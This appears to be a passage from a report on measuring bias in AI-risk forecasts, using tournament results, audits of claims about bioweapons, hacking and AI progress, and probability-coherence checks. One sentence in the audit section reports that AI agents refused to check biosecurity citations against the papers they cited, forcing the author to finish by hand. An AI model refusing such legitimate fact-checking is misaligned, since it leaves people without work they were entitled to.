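Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, which is an error towards reassurance if rapid progress counts as alarming. The experts also tend to give higher estimates of AI risk, but their smaller error may not make them better judges of that risk, because they expected more technical progress than the superforecasters on climate too, and there it made them less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was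 0.01 million.

An earlier series of contests produced a similar pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Knowledge of the field explains this at least as well as financial interest does. Neither Steinhardt's contests nor the XPT summary separates forecasters by employer.

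In the XPT, the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates for 2100 was close to zero across several kinds of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

But we cannot use this correlation to test whether bias carries over from near-term forecasts to estimates of catastrophe, because accuracy measures the size of errors and not their direction. Suppose everyone whose near-term forecasts are too high also gives a high estimate of catastrophe, and everyone whose forecasts are too low gives a low one. If the two kinds of error are equally large, accuracy will have no correlation with risk estimates, even though signed error will have a strong one. The analysis would need to be repeated with signed errors.

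Noise also weakens the observed correlation. If only 40% of the variation in scores over 38 questions reflects lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.19. With 169 people, the margin of error would be about 0.15. A result near zero therefore makes a strong link between skill and risk beliefs unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

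The online publication AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from people with much higher expectations of AI. The 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

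| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
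| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These errors went in both directions. The group expected too much progress on software repairs and too little on cybersecurity. It underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold.

Three more questions, more closely related to catastrophe, were whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger its models posed in cybersecurity, in autonomous behaviour, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, and a mean signed error of −0.48. Although most of the group believed in a serious risk of catastrophe, its median forecasts erred towards reassurance on all three questions.

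Three questions about OpenAI are too few to establish a bias, and OpenAI, an interested party, controlled the answers. The signed error therefore partly measures how well forecasters predicted the company's behaviour. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report greater danger, so a low forecast could reflect distrust of OpenAI rather than confidence in its models. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

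Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy was −0.014 against +0.059 on a scale where higher is better, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.39). Two groups can make different forecasts and still get similar accuracy scores, as Anna and Ben did. Each group's mean signed error would show whether one group forecast too high and the other too low.

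AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* comes closest to scoring forecasters by employer. The organisation, whose staff wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of rapid and dangerous AI progress, lists three of its own staff in the survey's rankings. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three were unusually accurate, but each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where he had predicted too much progress, which is the direction of error their organisation's outlook would suggest. Those questions are a selected part of their record, however, and they did especially well on public concern, where most forecasters' predictions were too high. The list also includes only staff who agreed to be named. Their colleague Eli Lifland kept his own result anonymous because he chose the scoring method and ruled on the answers.

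### Company leaders and the LEAP panel

Heads of AI companies often make public predictions with specific dates. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the first results of the expert panel LEAP, quotes several from late 2024 and 2025. Elon Musk, for example, called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. These included Musk's, one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In all four misses, the forecaster expected change sooner than it came.

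This is weak evidence that company leaders exaggerate. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, and a missed deadline counts the same whether the event happens six months late or never. Most public predictions also lack a probability. "Increasingly likely" could mean 30% or 90%, and the prediction's Brier score depends on which number is used.

LEAP avoids these problems by asking a fixed panel for numbers. In a round from April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked about a measure by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the round began. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast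 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record cannot fall, so the public's median was already too low. With more than seven months to go, the other two were likely to be too low as well. Panellists who answered in the last few days could have seen METR's result, so an analyst needs the exact date of each forecast. The institute published these medians for experts as a whole, so they do not show whether company staff were more accurate.

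Other LEAP questions will be harder to use. One from the panel's first round asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert answered 23%. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, so it has no ordinary Brier score. A more serious problem is that the panel will supply the answer, so the question cannot reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. If its members all underrate AI progress, they may vote that progress was slow and confirm their own forecast.

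### How many questions a test needs

Imagine that an analyst calculates Brier scores for company staff and for academics on each question and subtracts one from the other. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the analyst wants to detect an average difference of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level:

questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 71

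A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises the required number of questions to a little over 72, nearly twice as many as the XPT had resolved by mid-2025. Detecting whether a single group leans takes far more questions, because the full randomness of each outcome adds to the group's error. If a perfectly calibrated group forecasts 50% on every question, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting a lean of 0.05 would then require about 780 questions.

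This limit affects real tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In an earlier round, at the end of 2024, even a lead of 8.9 points was not statistically significant.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI progress are not. One unexpectedly good method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science within months. Whichever group had the higher forecasts then looks better on all of them. If the differences on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

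n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between questions, 72 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind cannot raise that number above ten.

The experts gave each of the four AI results in the XPT between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four came from a single surprise about the speed of AI progress, the combined ratio would be closer to that of one question, perhaps 3 to 1. Questions spread over several years and unrelated subjects would add more evidence than another dozen AI tests from the same year.

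### From near-term forecasts to catastrophe

Scoring reveals bias only on the questions it covers. To say anything about estimates of catastrophe, an analyst has to assume that people who lean one way about next year lean the same way about the end of the century. A simple breakdown shows what can go wrong:

probability of catastrophe = probability of very capable AI × probability of catastrophe if it arrives

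The risk of a catastrophe caused by very capable AI depends on how likely such AI is to arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Test scores mainly bear on the first probability. An engineer who gives very capable AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 0.8%. A philosopher who gives 30% and 40% puts it at 12%. If progress turns out to be fast, the engineer will have the better forecasting record and the lower estimate of risk, but that record won't show which of them is right about the second probability.

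In LEAP's forecasts of major risks, the median expert's estimate was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, so correcting a mistake about speed could change it by at most a factor of five. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which defined catastrophe somewhat differently, the worried and sceptical groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. For people who reason like the median expert, mistakes about speed could explain only a small part of such a gap.

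Even the link between test scores and very capable AI is disputed. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about when human-level AI will arrive largely because they disagree about how much test scores mean. Erdil could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

In August, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked ten predictions from January about what AI would do in 2026 and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected. It did not automatically raise its probabilities of extreme outcomes, partly because the milestones had been easy to specify, and AI systems tend to do better on easily specified tasks. This is a reasonable position, but it also shows how a forecaster can acknowledge an error in near-term forecasts and leave the probabilities of extreme outcomes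 unchanged.

Incentives may also differ between the two kinds of question. A forecaster whose answer will be checked next December has a reason to be careful, since a biased forecast will damage a public record. Nobody will score an estimate for 2100 in time to affect the forecaster's career. Company staff could therefore give honest forecasts of test scores and slanted estimates of catastrophe. Laster and colleagues mention a related possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which economists win attention by being permanently gloomy or cheerful because journalists know whom to call for an extreme view. In their main model, forecasters have to be right occasionally to benefit. Under the Rolodex hypothesis, economists can benefit without ever being right, and so can anyone forecasting an event that cannot be scored.

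Selecting forecasters for their accuracy during quiet years can favour those who underrate rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that it will not happen in ten years, and throughout such a decade a forecaster who says 0% will score better than one who correctly says 1%. The XPT's rule that nothing would change did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Forecasts can also be well calibrated in general but biased on important questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

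Researchers can partly test the assumption that a group's lean on near-term questions also holds for long-term risk. They could measure each group's signed error on questions closer to catastrophe, such as the number of serious AI accidents, and check whether it predicts the group's error five years ahead. They could also check the factual claims people make when they argue about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the institute hopes to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If a group's lean disappears between the one-year and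 the eight-year questions, there will be little reason to project it to 2100. If it persists, the case for projecting it will be stronger, but only for the kinds of question on which it persisted.

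## Checking the factual premises of arguments about catastrophe

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, but the arguments behind such estimates usually include claims about the present. For example, people who fear an engineered epidemic may say that chatbots already help amateurs make viruses, while people who don't may say that amateurs lack the laboratory skills. Researchers can test both claims without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Checks of claims about biology, hacking and the speed of AI progress have found some errors that overstated the danger and others that understated it. Most of these checks covered a single paper, claim or scenario rather than a fair sample of each side's arguments.

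### How an audit works

An auditor begins with a rule for choosing arguments, such as taking the 20 most-cited papers and essays on each side in a given year. Without a rule, the auditor could pick one side's weakest work. Two people separately list the factual claims each argument depends on, then resolve any differences between their lists before anyone looks up the evidence.

Most claims need rewriting before anyone can grade them. "AI helps terrorists" is too vague. A gradable version is "In mid-2025, people without laboratory training succeeded in making a virus more often with a language model than with the internet alone", which specifies the date, people, task and comparison. The auditor marks the claims that existing evidence could settle and counts the claims that it could not settle. Graders then mark each checkable claim true, false or unsettled, without knowing who made it. Hiding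 the author is difficult when a claim is famous, so the graders should come from both camps, and the auditor should report how often they agree.

AI systems could do some of the checking, but they may fail on the most sensitive subjects. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking a group of AI agents to check every statistic in the draft of his review against the papers it cited. This worked well until nearly every model he tried began refusing because of the subject matter, and he finished the checks by hand.

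The last step is to count the errors. A false claim that makes the risk look larger is an error towards alarm, and one that makes it look smaller is an error towards reassurance. But people mostly cite claims that support their own conclusion. Suppose worried authors make 60 alarming claims, sceptics make 40 reassuring ones, and 20% of each set are false. The auditor will find 12 errors towards alarm in one camp and 8 towards reassurance in the other, even if both camps were equally careful. To look for an effect of funding, it is better to compare people with different employers who make the same kind of claim, as in this invented example:

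| Who made the claim | Alarming claims that were false | Reassuring claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Academics | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Company staff are as reliable as academics when they make alarming claims, but wrong twice as often when they make reassuring ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so 50 claims of each kind are barely enough to detect it. If several authors repeat the same bad statistic, the repeats count as closer to one error than to several, so the auditor needs to check more claims.

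### Biological weapons

An early audit, *Propaganda or Science*, checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, which anyone can download and modify. None provided good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best support was Anthropic's statements about data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest was based on one experiment with no control group, so nobody could tell whether a chatbot taught the participants more than a search engine would have.

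A reader who commented on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that the necessary controlled experiments were missing, but thought the audit exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk. Some researchers who had tested an open model without a control group conceded that their results did not show a significant increase in the risk from non-experts, but said they were mainly concerned about future models. An auditor therefore has to record whether a claim is about present or future systems, because evidence about present systems cannot settle claims about later ones.

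One commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, a forum post about the audit, took the post's most important claim to be that Open Philanthropy was paying for low-quality science, through poor oversight or on purpose, but wasn't sure this was true. An audit of one paper cannot show it, because the audit doesn't include papers with other funders or papers that argue open models are safe.

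Later studies compared experts' expectations with measurements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, so most participants' forecasts were at least five years too late, an error in the reassuring direction.

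The next study found the opposite error. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received equipment and materials but no instructions. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from three companies. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each half would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

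| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the group with AI was too high by 22 percentage points, an error towards alarm. But part of the error was about amateurs' ability rather than AI's effect, especially among the virologists, who greatly overestimated how many amateurs would succeed without AI. The virologists' median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' implied that AI would double it. The superforecasters predicted the success rates more accurately, but were not clearly better at predicting how much AI would multiply them. There were only 17 virologists, so chance could also explain the differences between the groups.

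Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with language models and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial refutes the forecast of 27% but not the claim that AI doubles an amateur's chances. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, again with a wide range that includes no effect. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps recorded.

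Smaller trials are even less informative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of improvement. A grader who counted that as proof that AI does not help would err towards reassurance.

The result also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The claim that AI helps novices with biology is therefore true for problems solved at a computer but unsettled for laboratory work.

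Many people explained the gap between the two by "tacit knowledge", the skills people learn only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed records from the Active Site trial and found another cause. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. Wrong advice therefore caused part of the failure that had looked like clumsiness, and the 2026 models no longer give that advice.

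This weakens the reassuring claim but doesn't prove the alarming one, because nobody has yet shown that better advice would get more amateurs through the whole process. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026.

The reanalysis came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. SecureBio also helped measure o3's performance for the Forecasting Research Institute, and its staff contributed to the study by Zhang and colleagues. Some of its scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of experience. Several of the alarming grades therefore come from people with ties to each other and are less independent than they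 appear, though this doesn't make the results wrong, and others could check the notebooks.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) published *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* two weeks before the Active Site trial began. The title is a claim about the models of that time. A careful grader would mark the claim as unsettled, because the trial found no significant improvement but could not rule one out, and it did not test trained biologists.

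Some claims depend on one word, as when researchers reported using an AI model trained on genetic sequences to create "novel" bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The blogger eukaryote (2026) disputes the word in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, comparing the work to training a model on 134 copies of a famous poem and then prompting it with the poem's plot and opening words. The objection is more credible because eukaryote wants this research stopped and so had a reason to accept the more alarming description.

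### Hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model was a leap forward both in finding software flaws and in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a different verdict on each claim. Anthropic was right about exploiting flaws, because Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, three to thirteen months) across about fifteen tests, mostly of that ability.

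The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the increase may reflect greater spending rather than a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

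Sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests. This was true of an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations was much better at exploiting flaws. Some of the tests were also too easy to show the difference. A grader who did not record the version could mark the claim either true or false.

Outside evidence supported the alarming claims about Claude Mythos Preview, at least on exploiting flaws, even though Anthropic could profit from people believing them. A sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. The British government's AI Security Institute did, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up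 in a field that was already improving fast.

### Persuasion

Some arguments about catastrophe include the claim that AI could talk people into giving it power, or that it could covertly turn them against their own interests. An auditor should grade the claims about open and covert persuasion separately, because people may be more guarded when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its danger ratings in April 2025, so those ratings no longer help check either claim.

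A controlled trial could test both by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would have a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views on an economic policy. The second would spend several weeks using a chatbot that argued against their views whenever the policy came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The third would use an ordinary chatbot, so that researchers could subtract any change in opinion that would have happened anyway.

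Suppose only the open conversation changed people's minds. An author who cited that result to argue that AI could secretly steer a population would err towards alarm, and one who cited the lack of a covert effect to dismiss AI persuasion altogether would err in the opposite direction. A trial of one policy would still not settle the claim about covert influence, because a chatbot that raised the subject itself might have more effect.

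### Claims that progress will race ahead or stall

The "AI 2027" scenario depends on a chain of predictions about how quickly AI will improve. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They judged that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the scenario's descriptions were on track. On a test of software repairs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

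The authors deserve credit for publishing a result that showed slower progress than their scenario, but grading involved many choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, and taking the median prediction would have put it at 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of their forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, their low grade for AI's effect on research was arguably too harsh because they had overestimated the starting point.

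They also graded a prediction that AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their own danger ratings. Six days later, Hong and colleagues published the trial in which language models did not significantly help novices. The higher ratings show that the companies took the danger more seriously, but not that the models could provide such help. Outside graders might have marked the prediction unsettled.

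*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outside grader's check of the essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and stated in advance what evidence would change each grade. The essay's clear mistake was to expect open models to fade. Whether that mistake overstated or understated the risk depends on the argument. Anyone worried about terrorists using open models would say it understated the risk, since more people have access to capable AI than the essay expected.

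Reassuring claims need the same checks. "AI progress will hit a wall" can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline, so an auditor has to attach a date and a measure. Suppose a sceptic had predicted in late 2024 that AI test scores would stall during 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on everyday computer tasks and cybersecurity contests more than doubled, so the prediction would have been wrong in the reassuring direction.

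Narrower versions of the sceptics' claims did better. The AI Futures Project estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company carried out a training run in 2025 that was substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February. So a sceptic who predicted only that training runs would stop growing that year may have been right. In a controlled trial, METR found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. This supported the claim that AI was not yet speeding up skilled work, but only for the tools and programmers in the trial.

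### What an audit misses

The conclusion often depends most on claims that nobody can check. A typical argument about losing control of AI has three premises: companies will build systems more capable than people, some of these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and people will fail to stop them. Researchers have some evidence about the speed of progress and the behaviour of existing models, but very little about whether people could stop a system far more capable than any they have seen. Two authors could be right about every checkable claim and still disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

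In biology, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a future trial found that 25% of amateurs succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is only slightly more than double, so most of their disagreement must come from other beliefs, such as how many people would want to start an outbreak. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, likewise finds that turning test results into risk estimates takes assumptions that need better evidence.

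A claim can also be true but irrelevant to the argument. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that whether AI helps untrained people is probably the wrong question for existential risk. Trained biologists may be more dangerous, but GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that many important threats will need trials that are much harder to design. It recommends piloting studies of experts now. It also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects in the real world.

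The choice of which claims to check can decide the result. An auditor would find that experts had underestimated AI if the claims were about test scores, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's first biology study, but overestimated it if they were about laboratory work, as in the Active Site trial. To limit this, auditors could ask each author before grading how much their risk estimate would change if each claim were false, then give the most weight to the claims that would change it most.

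## Testing whether risk estimates obey the rules of probability

We can compare an author's probabilities with each other even though we can't check most premises about a future catastrophe against evidence. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is. Probabilities free of such mistakes are called coherent. Coherence is a weak requirement, since people have given coherent estimates of AI risk that differ by a factor of more than a million. When an author's estimates are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong, but we can rarely tell from this which one it is, or whether the author is biased towards alarm or reassurance.

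### The rules

Four rules cover most published estimates of AI risk:

1. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance must give a 90% chance to there being none.
2. A narrower event is no likelier than a wider one that includes it. Extinction caused by AI cannot be likelier than extinction from all causes together.
3. Risk cannot fall as the period gets longer, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100.
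4. Conditional estimates must combine to the unconditional one. Suppose someone gives very capable AI a 50% chance of arriving, and gives catastrophe a 10% chance if it arrives and 1% if it doesn't. The overall probability must be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

The rules apply to what a person believes at one time, and consistency over time needs a separate test.

The median answers in the XPT obey the second and third rules. The table shows the probabilities for extinction caused by AI.

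| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both rows rise with time and stay below the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. But the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times theirs for 2100. At least one row must be badly wrong, and the rules of probability can't show which.

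### Incoherence as a guaranteed loss

The usual argument for these rules is that anyone who breaks them would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument treats each probability as the price at which a forecaster would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to extinction through loss of control of AI, but only 5% to extinction from AI of any kind. A bettor could then sell the forecaster a ticket on extinction through loss of control for 10 cents and buy one from the forecaster on extinction from AI of any kind for 5 cents.

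If loss of control causes extinction, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out, so the forecaster loses 5 cents. If AI causes extinction in some other way, only the bettor's ticket pays, and the forecaster loses $1.05. If AI does not cause extinction, neither ticket pays, and the forecaster again loses 5 cents. Nobody could collect on such a bet, and a sensible person might refuse it, but the certain loss shows that the two estimates contradict each other. When a forecaster's estimates follow all the rules of probability, no set of bets can guarantee a loss.

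In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used rules like these to test AI systems whose answers people cannot grade. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. They found that GPT-4 often broke such rules, for instance by forecasting sporting records that got worse over time.

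Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the size of a contradiction by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. They calculated this for ten rules, using a simulated market with payoffs on a logarithmic scale. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q:

guaranteed profit = −2 × log(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

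A forecaster who gives each party in a two-party election a 60% chance of winning scores 0.04. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and probabilities of 50% and 60% score roughly 0.01. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

Even so, it penalizes contradictions too lightly when probabilities are small, as they often are in AI risk. The same calculation for the forecaster who said 10% and 5% gives about 0.009, which narrowly passes. A forecaster who gave 1% to the narrower event and 0.1% to the wider one would score only 0.005, despite rating the narrower event ten times as likely. For estimates of catastrophe, the difference in log-odds is a better measure of the contradiction. It is 0.7 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

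### Whether incoherent forecasts are less accurate

An excellent forecaster can still give estimates that contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, even though neither change could have affected the result. Such large errors were rare, and became rarer when the program searched more moves.

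Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, but consistency with other rules was a poor guide to accuracy. These correlations compare different forecasters, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's track record, from which he could calculate the right answer exactly. He asked each model for an overall probability and, in separate conversations, for the conditional estimates that should combine to give it. Within every model, errors tended to be larger when the direct answer was further from the combined one (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because when two answers to the same question are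 far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

The gap between the direct and combined answers did not show a general direction of error. When the two answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash were far apart, the combined one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Direct answers tended to be slightly higher than combined ones for some models and slightly lower for others. Potash also treated every probability below 1% as 1%, so his method would miss contradictions in the range where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie.

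Removing a contradiction does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) adjusted an AI forecaster's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. This removed every violation they checked for but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model with no special training also removed every violation when it reconciled the forecasts, but it made the score 4% worse. Their best method used a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, and it improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. An author who finds a contradiction in their own risk estimates would therefore do better to re-examine the argument than to adjust the numbers until they are consistent.

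### When a narrower question gets a higher answer

The AI Impacts surveys appear to break the second rule. In 2023, the median probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% for the narrower possibility that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the second as "weirdly more" than the first and suggested that the difference might have arisen because different people got the two questions.

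Because separate random groups answered the two questions, the narrower question could have had the higher median even if everyone obeyed the second rule. This could happen if the group that saw the narrower question happened to include more worried people. It could not have happened if the same people had answered both questions and all had obeyed the rule.

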